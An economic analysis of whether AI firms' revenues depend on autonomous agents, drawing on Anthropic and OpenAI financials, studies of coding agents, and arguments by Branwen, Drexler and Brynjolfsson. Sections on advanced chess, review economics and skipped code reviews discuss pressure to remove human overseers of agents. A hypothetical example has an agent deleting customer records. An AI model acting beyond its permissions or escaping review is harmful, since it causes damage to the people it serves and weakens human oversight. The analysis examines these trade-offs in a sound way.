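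Competition could easily push the sellers' share toward the bottom of the table. In the office with ten clerks, software that does the work of four of them saves $240,000 a year in wages. Suppose it costs the vendor $20,000 to run. A vendor with no rivals can charge $200,000, and the office still comes out ahead. If a second vendor offers something just as good for $150,000, the first has to match it or lose the sale. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other as long as the price stays above $20,000, because a thin margin is better than no sale. The price may end up around $24,000, a tenth of the wages saved. The office keeps the remaining $216,000 until its competitors buy the same software and cut their prices, and then its customers get most of the benefit.

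An AI company could fully automate a job and still earn poor returns, because price competition can lower what it charges without reducing the amount of labor it replaces. A company that keeps less of each saved wage also has to replace more wages to reach the same revenue.

There is already some price competition. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win market share from Anthropic, and priced Terra 50% below two other models in its lineup. Anthropic told investors that one of its latest models completes tasks for 40% less than its predecessor, according to *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026). Anthropic also warns in its filing that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models if the extra capabilities of the most advanced ones don't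 justify their cost.

Revenue doesn't have to fall when prices do. If the price of a task falls by 40%, customers have to buy 67% more tasks to keep revenue constant. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that its customers must have increased their use by far more than that. The company also points to its growth after an earlier price cut on a model it launched in November 2025.

Anthropic's margins also suggest that competition is still far from driving prices down to running costs. Xataka puts its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at 85% for the first half of 2026. With running costs of $20,000, the clerks' software would have to sell for about $133,000 to earn the same margin. But gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models, and models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according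 to its filing. The newsletter OnlyCFO calculates that the margin in the first half would drop to about 55.5% if half of research and development counted as a direct cost. Anthropic can apparently keep charging well above running costs for the best available model only if it replaces that model about twice a year.

AI sellers could earn the same revenue by making workers more productive, without any employer cutting wages. If AI made all knowledge workers 10% more productive, and their employers had a use for the extra output, they would add $4 trillion a year to the $40 trillion. Anthropic would need to capture about 11% of that gain to take in $423 billion, and Anthropic and OpenAI together would need about 19%. The 10% figure is invented, and rivals would compete away part of this gain too. Still, if AI can replace a sizable share of office work, it can presumably also raise productivity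 by a tenth, so the second premise looks false if "labor budgets" means wages that employers stop paying.

A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, namely that revenue from businesses would have to grow with the value of the work that AI does or improves. The $775 billion that the two companies would need is 85% of the current revenue of the 76 software and IT services companies in the S&P 1500, so taking over existing software budgets would probably not be enough. Some of the revenue might be money that employers would otherwise have spent on new staff.

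### What Anthropic's customers pay for

In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by use and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Customers who pay by use are charged for tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Subscribers pay for plans such as Pro and Max (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*). In the first half of 2026, payments by use made up 83% of revenue, or about $13.5 billion.

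Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, from $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst of internet companies, calculated that monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, The Irish Times reports. Even 4% a month compounds to 60% a year, more than the 44% a year that the offer price requires. Growth seems to have picked up since the third quarter, as the $81 billion run rate at the listing was well above that quarter's pace.

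The reason for the slowdown matters because coding is the main work for which Anthropic has found very large demand. The Irish Times argues that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding. If programmers and their employers already buy most of what they want, Anthropic can reach $423 billion only by selling to occupations that buy much less from it today.

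Zvi offers explanations unrelated to market size: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected sales to recover once customers could use Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects, though The Irish Times points out that these normally show up in mature businesses. The apparent recovery in the autumn fits a temporary problem better than a saturated market, but it covers only a few weeks of sales.

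The most useful figure for a single product is the run rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investor blog InterCapital. *Anthropic*, a June analyst note for the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), also includes the second figure. Anthropic's total run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its first-quarter revenue annualizes to about $19 billion, so Claude Code probably brought in between 13% and 28% of the total in February. Quarterly revenue has more than tripled since, and Claude Code's share could have changed a lot in either direction.

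Even an up-to-date figure for Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue would understate the share that comes from agents. Albergotti notes that Anthropic's models also power products from coding startups such as Cursor and Replit. When one of these companies pays for tokens, Anthropic records ordinary usage revenue, whether the tokens went to an agent that wrote a whole program or to a tool that suggested the next line. The startup's customers may be paying from a software budget, a hiring budget or their own pockets.

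Most of the revenue comes from large customers. Those who spend at least $100,000 a year provided about $12 billion, or 74%, of revenue in the first half, PYMNTS reports. There were more than 11,900 of them by the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, which works out to an average of $1.7 billion each.

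Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. In the third quarter, more than half of its large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Large customers now pay an average of about $2 million a year. If Anthropic's annual revenue reached $423 billion and the same 11,900 customers still provided 74% of it, they would have to pay an average of about $26 million each. That equals the pay of 260 employees at an illustrative $100,000 each, a small part of the payroll at most Fortune 500 companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 are already among these customers. Anthropic will presumably win more customers too, so the average need not rise that far.

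It is hard to tell which budgets the money comes from now. Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.3% of a $24 trillion wage bill, so national statistics would not easily show whether employers are paying for it by leaving a few positions unfilled, canceling other software or accepting lower profits for a while.

Some of Anthropic's revenue almost certainly doesn't come from wages. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months. According to the article, these customers probably include AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. A lab that does this is spending its research budget, and Anthropic would lose the revenue if it managed to enforce its terms.

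### What OpenAI's customers pay for

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.7 billion in the second. Half came from businesses and half from individual users, Friar said in an interview that Infobae describes. Business revenue doubled over the quarter and consumer revenue rose by 20%. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers, which matches the reported $6.7 billion total. Businesses therefore provided roughly three quarters of the growth.

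OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said most revenue now comes from businesses, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That differs from Friar's figure, but both could be right. If business and consumer revenue were equal over the quarter as a whole, but business revenue was growing much faster, it would have been ahead by September.

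About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week. Consumer revenue is $5 billion a quarter, or about $17 a month per subscriber, including a little from advertising. Some subscribers use ChatGPT for their jobs, but few can be paying for it with money that would otherwise have gone to an employee. This consumer revenue is the clearest case of AI revenue that doesn't come from labor budgets. At $20 billion a year, it already exceeds the revenue of most software companies, but it is only about 6% of the $352 billion that OpenAI's valuation requires under the illustrative assumptions.

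It is less clear where the business half of the revenue comes from. Friar credits part of the growth to coding products, which include OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But in Infobae's account she gives no separate figures for Codex, Dots or ordinary business subscriptions to ChatGPT.

OpenAI told investors that its September run rate was almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). This is consistent with a $10 billion quarter. September would have brought in about $4.2 billion. If investors were right to put the August run rate at about $40 billion, August would have brought in about $3.3 billion, leaving a believable $2.5 billion for July. Press reports in late September had earlier put the run rate near $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a $10 billion quarter. That would mean revenue of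 about $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. The average for those two months would be $2.1 billion, less than the monthly average for the second quarter.

There are three accounts of where the higher number came from:

- A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it came mainly from an attempt to produce figures comparable with Anthropic's, which include sales through cloud partners such as Amazon.
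- Another person told CNBC that it counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with companies like the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.
- Investors took their August estimate of $40 billion and added growth of 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*.

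The last calculation gives $68 billion, the same figure CNBC had reported. All three accounts may be partly true. If the 70% growth rate included sales through partners and the $40 billion did not, investors who combined them were mixing two accounting methods.

The same difference affects any comparison between the two companies. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and the marketplace's fee as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, iXBT reports. Cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and in 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales, according to a Reuters analysis. If both figures still held in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue after fees was about $15.7 billion, still more than 1.5 times OpenAI's.

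### Which revenue comes from agents

The table sorts reported revenue by whether customers are paying for agents. The classifications are inferences from what each product does. Claude Code's revenue is also part of Anthropic's usage and subscription revenue, so adding the rows together would count it twice.

| Revenue | Latest figure | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $2.5 billion run rate in February 2026 | Agentic | It writes, runs and corrects code over many steps |
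| Anthropic, paid by use | About $13.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | Undeterminable | Customers pay per token for agents, chatbots and fixed scripts alike |
| Anthropic, subscriptions | Up to $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026 | Undeterminable | The same plan can cover both the chatbot and Claude Code |
| OpenAI, individual users | About $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Probably mostly non-agentic | Most people use ChatGPT for answers, though it can also browse and carry out tasks |
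| OpenAI, businesses | About $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Undeterminable | The total combines Codex and Dots with ordinary ChatGPT plans and direct access to models |

OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. Roughly $5 billion of that, or 19%, probably paid mostly for answers rather than work by agents. The published categories don't show whether most of the other $22 billion came from agents, but the pattern of growth suggests that a good deal of it did. The Irish Times reports that Claude Code drove Anthropic's surge early in the year, and Friar cites coding products and agents to explain why OpenAI's business revenue doubled. But executives who are raising money have a reason to emphasize the products that most excite investors, and new models and price cuts would also have increased sales of plain answers.

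Usage data can't fill this gap. Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has drawn on Claude usage data to study how AI is changing the economy. It distinguishes automated use, where a person hands a task over to Claude, from collaborative use, where the two work on it together. But shares of use can differ from shares of revenue because some tasks need far more tokens than others. If a customer runs 60 collaborative tasks that take 5,000 tokens each and 40 automated ones that take 100,000 each, automated use makes up 40% of the tasks but 93% of the tokens. If that customer pays per token, nearly all of its spending goes to automated use. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for any mix of the two.

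Automated use also differs from agentic use. The insurer's script automates claims handling without an agent, while a programmer who keeps correcting a coding agent as it works is collaborating with it. To find out how much of their revenue depends on agents, the companies would have to break down sales by whether a person approved each step, and neither does.

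## Whether selling labor requires autonomous agents

Without that breakdown, we have to test the third premise, that only autonomous agents can win labor budgets, by looking at how agents and answering tools perform at work. The insurer's script shows that the premise is false if taken literally, but much paid work is too irregular for a script.

The claim that selling labor requires autonomous agents could mean two things. The weaker claim is that an agent earns more per task than a tool that only answers questions. The stronger claim is that AI companies can earn enough to justify their valuations only with agents that take on broad goals and can use whatever accounts, systems and money those goals require. The stronger claim is false if companies could earn enough from agents with narrow permissions, such as a coding agent that can edit one project but can't send email or make payments.

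### People as the slowest step

The usual commercial argument for agents is that people slow AI down. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If people account for a share h of the time a task takes now, and they keep doing their part, AI can't make the task more than 1/h times as fast, however good it gets. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while a rival without an overseer can.

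Branwen also doubts that human overseers will stay useful. His example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the people mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, sometimes just misclicks, increasingly caused the teams' losses. Branwen expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse than the alternative. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many agents failing at once may slow or stop adoption, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

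Chess and trading are favorable cases for this argument because the result arrives quickly and everyone agrees on how to score it, so a firm can soon tell whether its overseer is adding anything. The quality of a legal memo or a marketing plan is much harder to judge, and the person who approves it may be the only one who knows what the client wanted.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also give better answers. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which sources to consult should outperform one that can't. And since an agent can always choose to take no action, he reasons, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. If he is right, a company that sold only answers would fall behind even in the market for answers. But he defines action very broadly. One of his examples is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights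 some parts of its input more than others, which every plain chatbot already uses. A vendor can therefore have many of the advantages he lists and still leave every action in the world to people. Choosing experiments or browsing for an hour is different, because the system then needs at least some means of acting in the world.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also claims that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that developers are deliberately making agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales growth is consistent with this, but customers can want agents without wanting them to have unlimited autonomy.

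### What an agent saves on one task

The savings from an AI tool depend on how much employee time a task still takes. In a hypothetical example, an employee who costs $60 an hour takes an hour to do a task. With an answering tool, the task takes 40 minutes, which saves $20. With an agent, the employee spends only 15 minutes briefing it and reviewing the result, which saves $45.

Agents also fail. If the employee has to redo 20% of the runs by hand, the expected time is

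15 + 0.20 × 60 = 27 minutes,

and the saving drops to $33. The agent falls behind the answering tool once it fails more than about 42% of the time, because 15 + 0.42 × 60 is about 40 minutes. An employee who redoes the failed runs with the answering tool does better, at 23 minutes per task, and should keep using the agent until it fails more than 62.5% of the time.

Rare disasters can matter more than ordinary failures. At a failure rate of 20%, the agent has a $13 advantage per task over the tool. Suppose each task also carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the agent does $130,000 of damage, for example by deleting a customer's records. The expected loss from that damage is $13 per task, which cancels the advantage.

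| Way of doing the task | Employee's expected time | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Answering tool | 40 minutes | $20 |
| Agent that never fails | 15 minutes | $45 |
| Agent, 20% of runs redone by hand | 27 minutes | $33 |
| Agent, 20% of runs redone with the answering tool | 23 minutes | $37 |
| Agent, 20% redone by hand, one-in-10,000 chance of losing $130,000 | 27 minutes | $20 |
| The same agent, with permissions that limit the loss to $13,000 | 27 minutes | $31.70 |

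Permissions that limit the damage from a disaster to a tenth recover most of the value lost to that risk, but they might also stop the agent from finishing some tasks. In this example, the restricted agent is still the better choice if the restrictions raise its failure rate by less than 19.5 percentage points. A customer could therefore prefer narrow permissions purely to save money.

With the same numbers, whether dropping the review saves money depends on the cost of an undetected failure. Suppose briefing takes 5 of the 15 minutes, review takes the other 10, and review catches every failure. The task costs $27 with review. Without it, the task costs $5 plus 20% of the cost of an undetected failure, so dropping review saves money only if such a failure costs less than $110. If the agent fails 2% of the time instead of 20%, the threshold rises to $560. Better agents therefore make it worthwhile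 to remove the reviewer from more tasks, as Branwen expects, but review still saves money when an undetected failure would cost thousands of dollars.

The agent's vendor may not be able to collect the $33. If competition has made answering tools nearly free, customers will pay at most $13 per task for the agent, and the vendor has to cover the agent's extra computing out of that. The modest version of the premise, that agents earn more per task, is therefore plausible wherever agents are fairly reliable and their mistakes cost little, but the advantage may be much smaller than the wages an agent appears to save.

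### What happened when programmers adopted agents

Software development offers the best evidence, since programmers adopted agents early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and compared each adopter with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier.

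The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A "sync" agent edits and runs code while the developer watches and approves its changes. An "async" agent takes an assigned task and works on it alone until it has something to submit. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete had increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 36%. Sync agents added 109% of the developer's earlier output and async agents added 34%, for a total increase of about 180%.

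The increase in finished software was far smaller. The table gives the combined effect of all three tools at successive stages of production.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

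Most of the increase in commits came from sync agents, which developers supervised. Async agents, which fit the definition of an autonomous agent most clearly, provided only about a fifth of it. This counts against the view that most of the money comes from removing the person. But the comparison is imperfect, because developers chose their own tools and many used async agents in addition to sync agents. The study also counts a commit as an async agent's work only if it belongs to a pull request that the agent submitted. A programmer who let Claude Code run unattended on a laptop would be counted as supervising it, so the 34% figure for async agents may be too low.

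The data end in December 2025, several generations of models ago. Early adopters of Claude Code became much more productive when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, so today's effects could well be larger. But Demirer and colleagues cite a randomized trial from 2025 in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much lower figure for AI coding tools in general than Demirer and colleagues do. It uses a classifier to find AI-written Python code in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, and estimates that AI raised their quarterly output by 3.6%. This estimate averages over heavy users and developers who hardly use AI, which probably explains part of the gap.

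### Why the gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference between code and releases with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human work. If the supply of code grows by a factor A and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on code to begin with, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and code is a poor substitute for review. With an invented θ of 0.5, doubling the code increases the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited free code increases it by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the effective human work doubles the output.

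Branwen could cite this result as a reason to automate the reviewers too. If human review limits how much of the earlier work gets released, removing the reviewer is worth more than making the coding agent faster. But the model equally supports selling tools to human reviewers, because a tool used at a late stage loses less of its effect before release than one used early. Software that helps a person review twice as many changes could therefore be very valuable, and it might only need to explain a change or estimate the chance that it will break something. That product would be non-agentic, although much of the demand for it would come from companies that run coding agents.

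### Companies already skip some reviews

At least one company has responded to having more code than people can read by having them review a smaller share of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that introduced what the study calls a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

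If the 89% applies to the same early 2025 baseline, 11 of every 100 pull requests went without human review then. For every 100 pull requests in that period, the company later had 310, about 99 of which went without human review. The number of unreviewed pull requests therefore grew about ninefold, though people still reviewed most pull requests. When developers did review AI-written pull requests, they put in more effort. After controlling for author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

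*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds something similar in the public code of 224 organizations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from developers who ran fleets of agents. Those developers were already less careful before such agents were in use, since people reviewed only about half of their pull requests in early 2024. In general, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for human-written ones, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. So AI use may matter less than who is using it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people and AI produced together closed without explicit review.

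These studies are good evidence for Branwen's prediction that people will stop reviewing agents' work when there is too much of it. They don't show that the companies earned more by dropping review, or what the unreviewed changes will cost later. They also don't show any demand for open-ended autonomy, because a pull request is a small job within one project that the company can test automatically and programmers can usually reverse.

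Profits have been slower to respond than output. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that many companies are paying for agents before they can show a return, and some will presumably stop paying if that continues. Agents may still be saving money, because a company whose rivals use the same agents may have to pass the savings on to its customers.

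People also remain involved in long tasks at OpenAI, which perhaps has the strongest incentive to remove them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's September figures, over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. An agent that needs occasional help can still save a lot of time, but a customer can't yet leave it to work alone for a day.

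### How far narrow permissions go

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could automate nearly everything without open-ended agents. In his view, customers value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and AI can increasingly develop new services too. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services". He argues that economic and military competition would push companies to build all of these services, but would not by itself require a general agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

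Drexler explicitly counts agents with stable, bounded tasks as services, not only systems that sell answers, so a coding agent restricted to one project would qualify. He argues against the ambitious version of the third premise but not the modest one.

Drexler uses biomedical research to illustrate how people and AI systems might divide the work. Different AI systems would develop techniques, model biological processes and manage projects, while people would oversee funding decisions, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. He notes that law and institutional rules typically require this oversight, so a fully autonomous system would not give the customer a usable product. He adds that design work includes finding out what people want, so those who supply that guidance are doing part of the job, not merely slowing it down.

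Drexler agrees with Branwen that in trading and missile defense, whoever waits for a person to decide may lose. They disagree about bigger decisions, where Drexler thinks the pressure to act without a person weakens because the choices are less urgent and mistakes do more harm. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also take their time choosing a plan that is later carried out very fast. The United States, for example, has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the plans provide for an immediate counterstrike. A company could similarly set a refund policy and let an agent pay any claim that meets it.

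The refund agent also shows why the two arguments are more compatible than they look. Branwen objects to waiting for approval, while Drexler wants to limit each system's scope. An agent that can pay refunds of up to $50 without approval for each one, but can do little else, addresses both concerns.

Drexler wrote before today's AI products existed, and he gives engineering arguments, not sales figures. He expected companies to combine many specialized components. Instead, frontier developers sell one general model for many kinds of work, so the limits on what it does have to come largely from the permissions each customer sets. Customers may widen those permissions gradually as the agent proves reliable. Drexler sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects that someone will build general agents unless others prevent it, partly because the services would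 make them easier to build.

### More valuable than copying workers

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford University economist Erik Brynjolfsson questions whether imitating workers is the most valuable use of AI. He imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from new goods and services. Similarly, Amazon became valuable by combining people and machines to offer a far larger selection, with reviews, at any hour, rather than by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops.

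Brynjolfsson also points out how hard it is to automate a whole job. A 2018 study he worked on looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for instance, reads mammograms but has 26 other tasks, such as comforting patients and agreeing on treatment with other doctors. The study predates today's agents, but a vendor that can do only part of a job still sells to an employer who keeps the worker, so at least part of its revenue comes from augmenting labor.

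Agents can augment workers too. For example, a scientist who can't program can use one to build an instrument's control software. Brynjolfsson's argument would therefore help a company selling narrow agents as much as one selling only answers.

Creating more value for society also doesn't necessarily bring the AI vendor more revenue. Brynjolfsson favors augmentation partly because workers who remain indispensable can insist on a share of the gains, which leaves less for everyone else. In a made-up example, augmentation creates $100 of value and the vendor keeps 10% of it, while automation creates $60 and the vendor keeps 25%. The vendor then earns $10 from augmentation and $15 from automation.

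Brynjolfsson believes that managers and investors already favor automation too much. Replacing one task at a time is easy to organize and measure. Labor is the largest item in most companies' budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. US taxes encourage this too, since in 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. At first, vendors will find it easier to sell a replacement for an existing expense than a new way of working. But they don't have to sell open-ended agents to do this, because narrow agents and scripts can also cut costs.

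### Whether only open-ended autonomy earns enough

In the task example, an agent that never fails saves $45 out of $60 and leaves the employee with $15 worth of briefing and review. Eliminating the briefing and review can add at most $15 to the saving, or a third. The larger benefit would be in volume. In an eight-hour day, an employee completes 8 of these tasks by hand, 12 with the answering tool and about 18 with the agent that fails 20% of the time. An agent that needed neither briefing nor review could complete as many as the customer was willing to pay for.

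Extra output is valuable only if someone wants it, and the app marketplaces suggest that demand can run out well before supply does. AI research may be an exception, because a developer with enough computing power could use the results of thousands more experiments. Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI depends on this kind of work. But even in AI research, Drexler argues, people can set the goals, assess the results and watch for danger without approving each experiment, so their involvement need not slow the research.

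If Anthropic kept 25% of the saved wages, its AI would have to save about 7% of knowledge workers' pay to bring in the revenue that the offer price requires. A narrow agent that saves $33 out of every $60, as in the example, would have to take on about 13% of all knowledge work, measured by wages. If Anthropic kept only 10%, the agent would have to take on about 32%. Both shares are very large for one company's products, but neither requires agents that can do whole jobs or act without limits on their permissions.

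Nobody has shown that narrow agents can take over that much work outside software. Programming suits them unusually well because tests catch many mistakes and every change leaves a record. In other occupations, failures may be harder to notice, and a useful agent may need broad permissions. An agent that handles a company's purchasing, for example, has to read contracts, write to suppliers and commit money. If most office work is like that, customers who want more savings will have to grant agents wider powers, and the ambitious version of the premise will look stronger. Wider powers would also increase the risk of an expensive mistake, so some customers would probably keep a person in charge of payments.

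## What a company selling only answers could earn

A company that gave up all agents, including narrow ones, could still earn money from answers in four ways. It could charge consumers a subscription, show advertising to people who don't pay, sell employers seats (accounts for individual employees), and charge other companies each time their software sends a question to its model through an API (application programming interface). The insurer whose script queries a model for the probability of fraud would be an API customer.

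### Web search as a precedent

Google Search is the best evidence that answers can support a very large business. Google returns links and often a written answer, and the user decides what to do next. Search brought in $224.6 billion in 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), a blog post on the results of Google's parent company. That figure includes ads in a few other Google products, such as Maps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports $63.35 billion for the same category in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than six times OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter, and equals a rate of about $253 billion a year.

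Google said in 2024 that seven of its products had more than 2 billion monthly users each, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. It seems safe to assume that Search is one of them, so it earned at most about $112 per user in 2025. If Search has 4 billion users, which is only a guess, it earned about $56 per user.

Alphabet doesn't publish a profit for Search alone. Its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* gives an operating profit of $139.4 billion on revenue of $342.7 billion for Google Services, which combines Search with YouTube, subscriptions and devices. That is a margin of 41%. Alphabet's overall margin was 32%, because its cloud business is less profitable and its experimental businesses lose money.

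Search ads earn so much because they reach people who are about to spend money. Advertisers bid for places next to the results and usually pay only when someone clicks. Suppose a plumber makes $100 profit on each job, and one click in 20 leads to a job. Each click is worth $5 to the plumber, who can bid up to that amount without losing money. Rival plumbers make the same calculation and push the bids up, and much of the profit goes to Google.

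It is less clear that AI answers can earn as much as a page of links. Search revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to results that the stockbroker James Sharp republished, but by only about 12% in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of queries was growing faster than at any time in the past five years. Revenue per query therefore probably grew more slowly than before, or fell. *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026), from the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, says that AI-powered searches have so far been less lucrative than traditional ones, though early results from ads placed in them are encouraging.

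### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Six weeks later, the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August. In early December, Friar put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure followed Cyber Monday, when retailers advertise unusually heavily, so $2 billion may be a better guide to normal sales.

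OpenAI has told investors to expect much more, forecasting ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Even if ads had earned money at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch until the end of August and $3 billion since then, they would bring in only about $1.5 billion in 2026.

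The 2030 forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 in revenue per user. ChatGPT now has a little over 1 billion and earns about $3 per user at the December run rate. Revenue per user would have to grow twelvefold while the number of users nearly tripled. About 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad in August, according to Similarweb data in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. If that share hasn't changed much, putting an ad on every response would roughly quadruple revenue, and OpenAI would still have to triple revenue per user through higher prices, heavier use or sales in more countries.

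Outside forecasts of AI advertising revenue vary widely. In July the research firm Emarketer expected all AI companies together to earn $5.41 billion from advertising in 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). That estimate now looks too low, because OpenAI's ad run rate alone is already more than half of it. The securities firm New Street Research projects that OpenAI will pass $100 billion in less than four years, MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reports. Meta took 17 years to reach that level, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026).

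OpenAI's own forecasts have also changed a lot. The Information describes an earlier projection of $110 billion in total through 2030 from users who don't pay, presumably including shopping revenue. The yearly ad forecasts that Axios reported add up to $191.5 billion, although OpenAI had been selling ads for only about two months.

ChatGPT may be able to reach the higher figures without taking all the money from Google. PYMNTS cites another Similarweb finding, that 83% of the queries that triggered an ad in ChatGPT would not have triggered one in Google Shopping, Google's product listings. Someone asking how to stop a basement from flooding may need a pump without having searched for one. But that person is further from buying than someone who searches for a pump, so each ad may be worth less. The comparison also leaves out Google's ordinary text ads, which might have appeared for some of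 the same queries.

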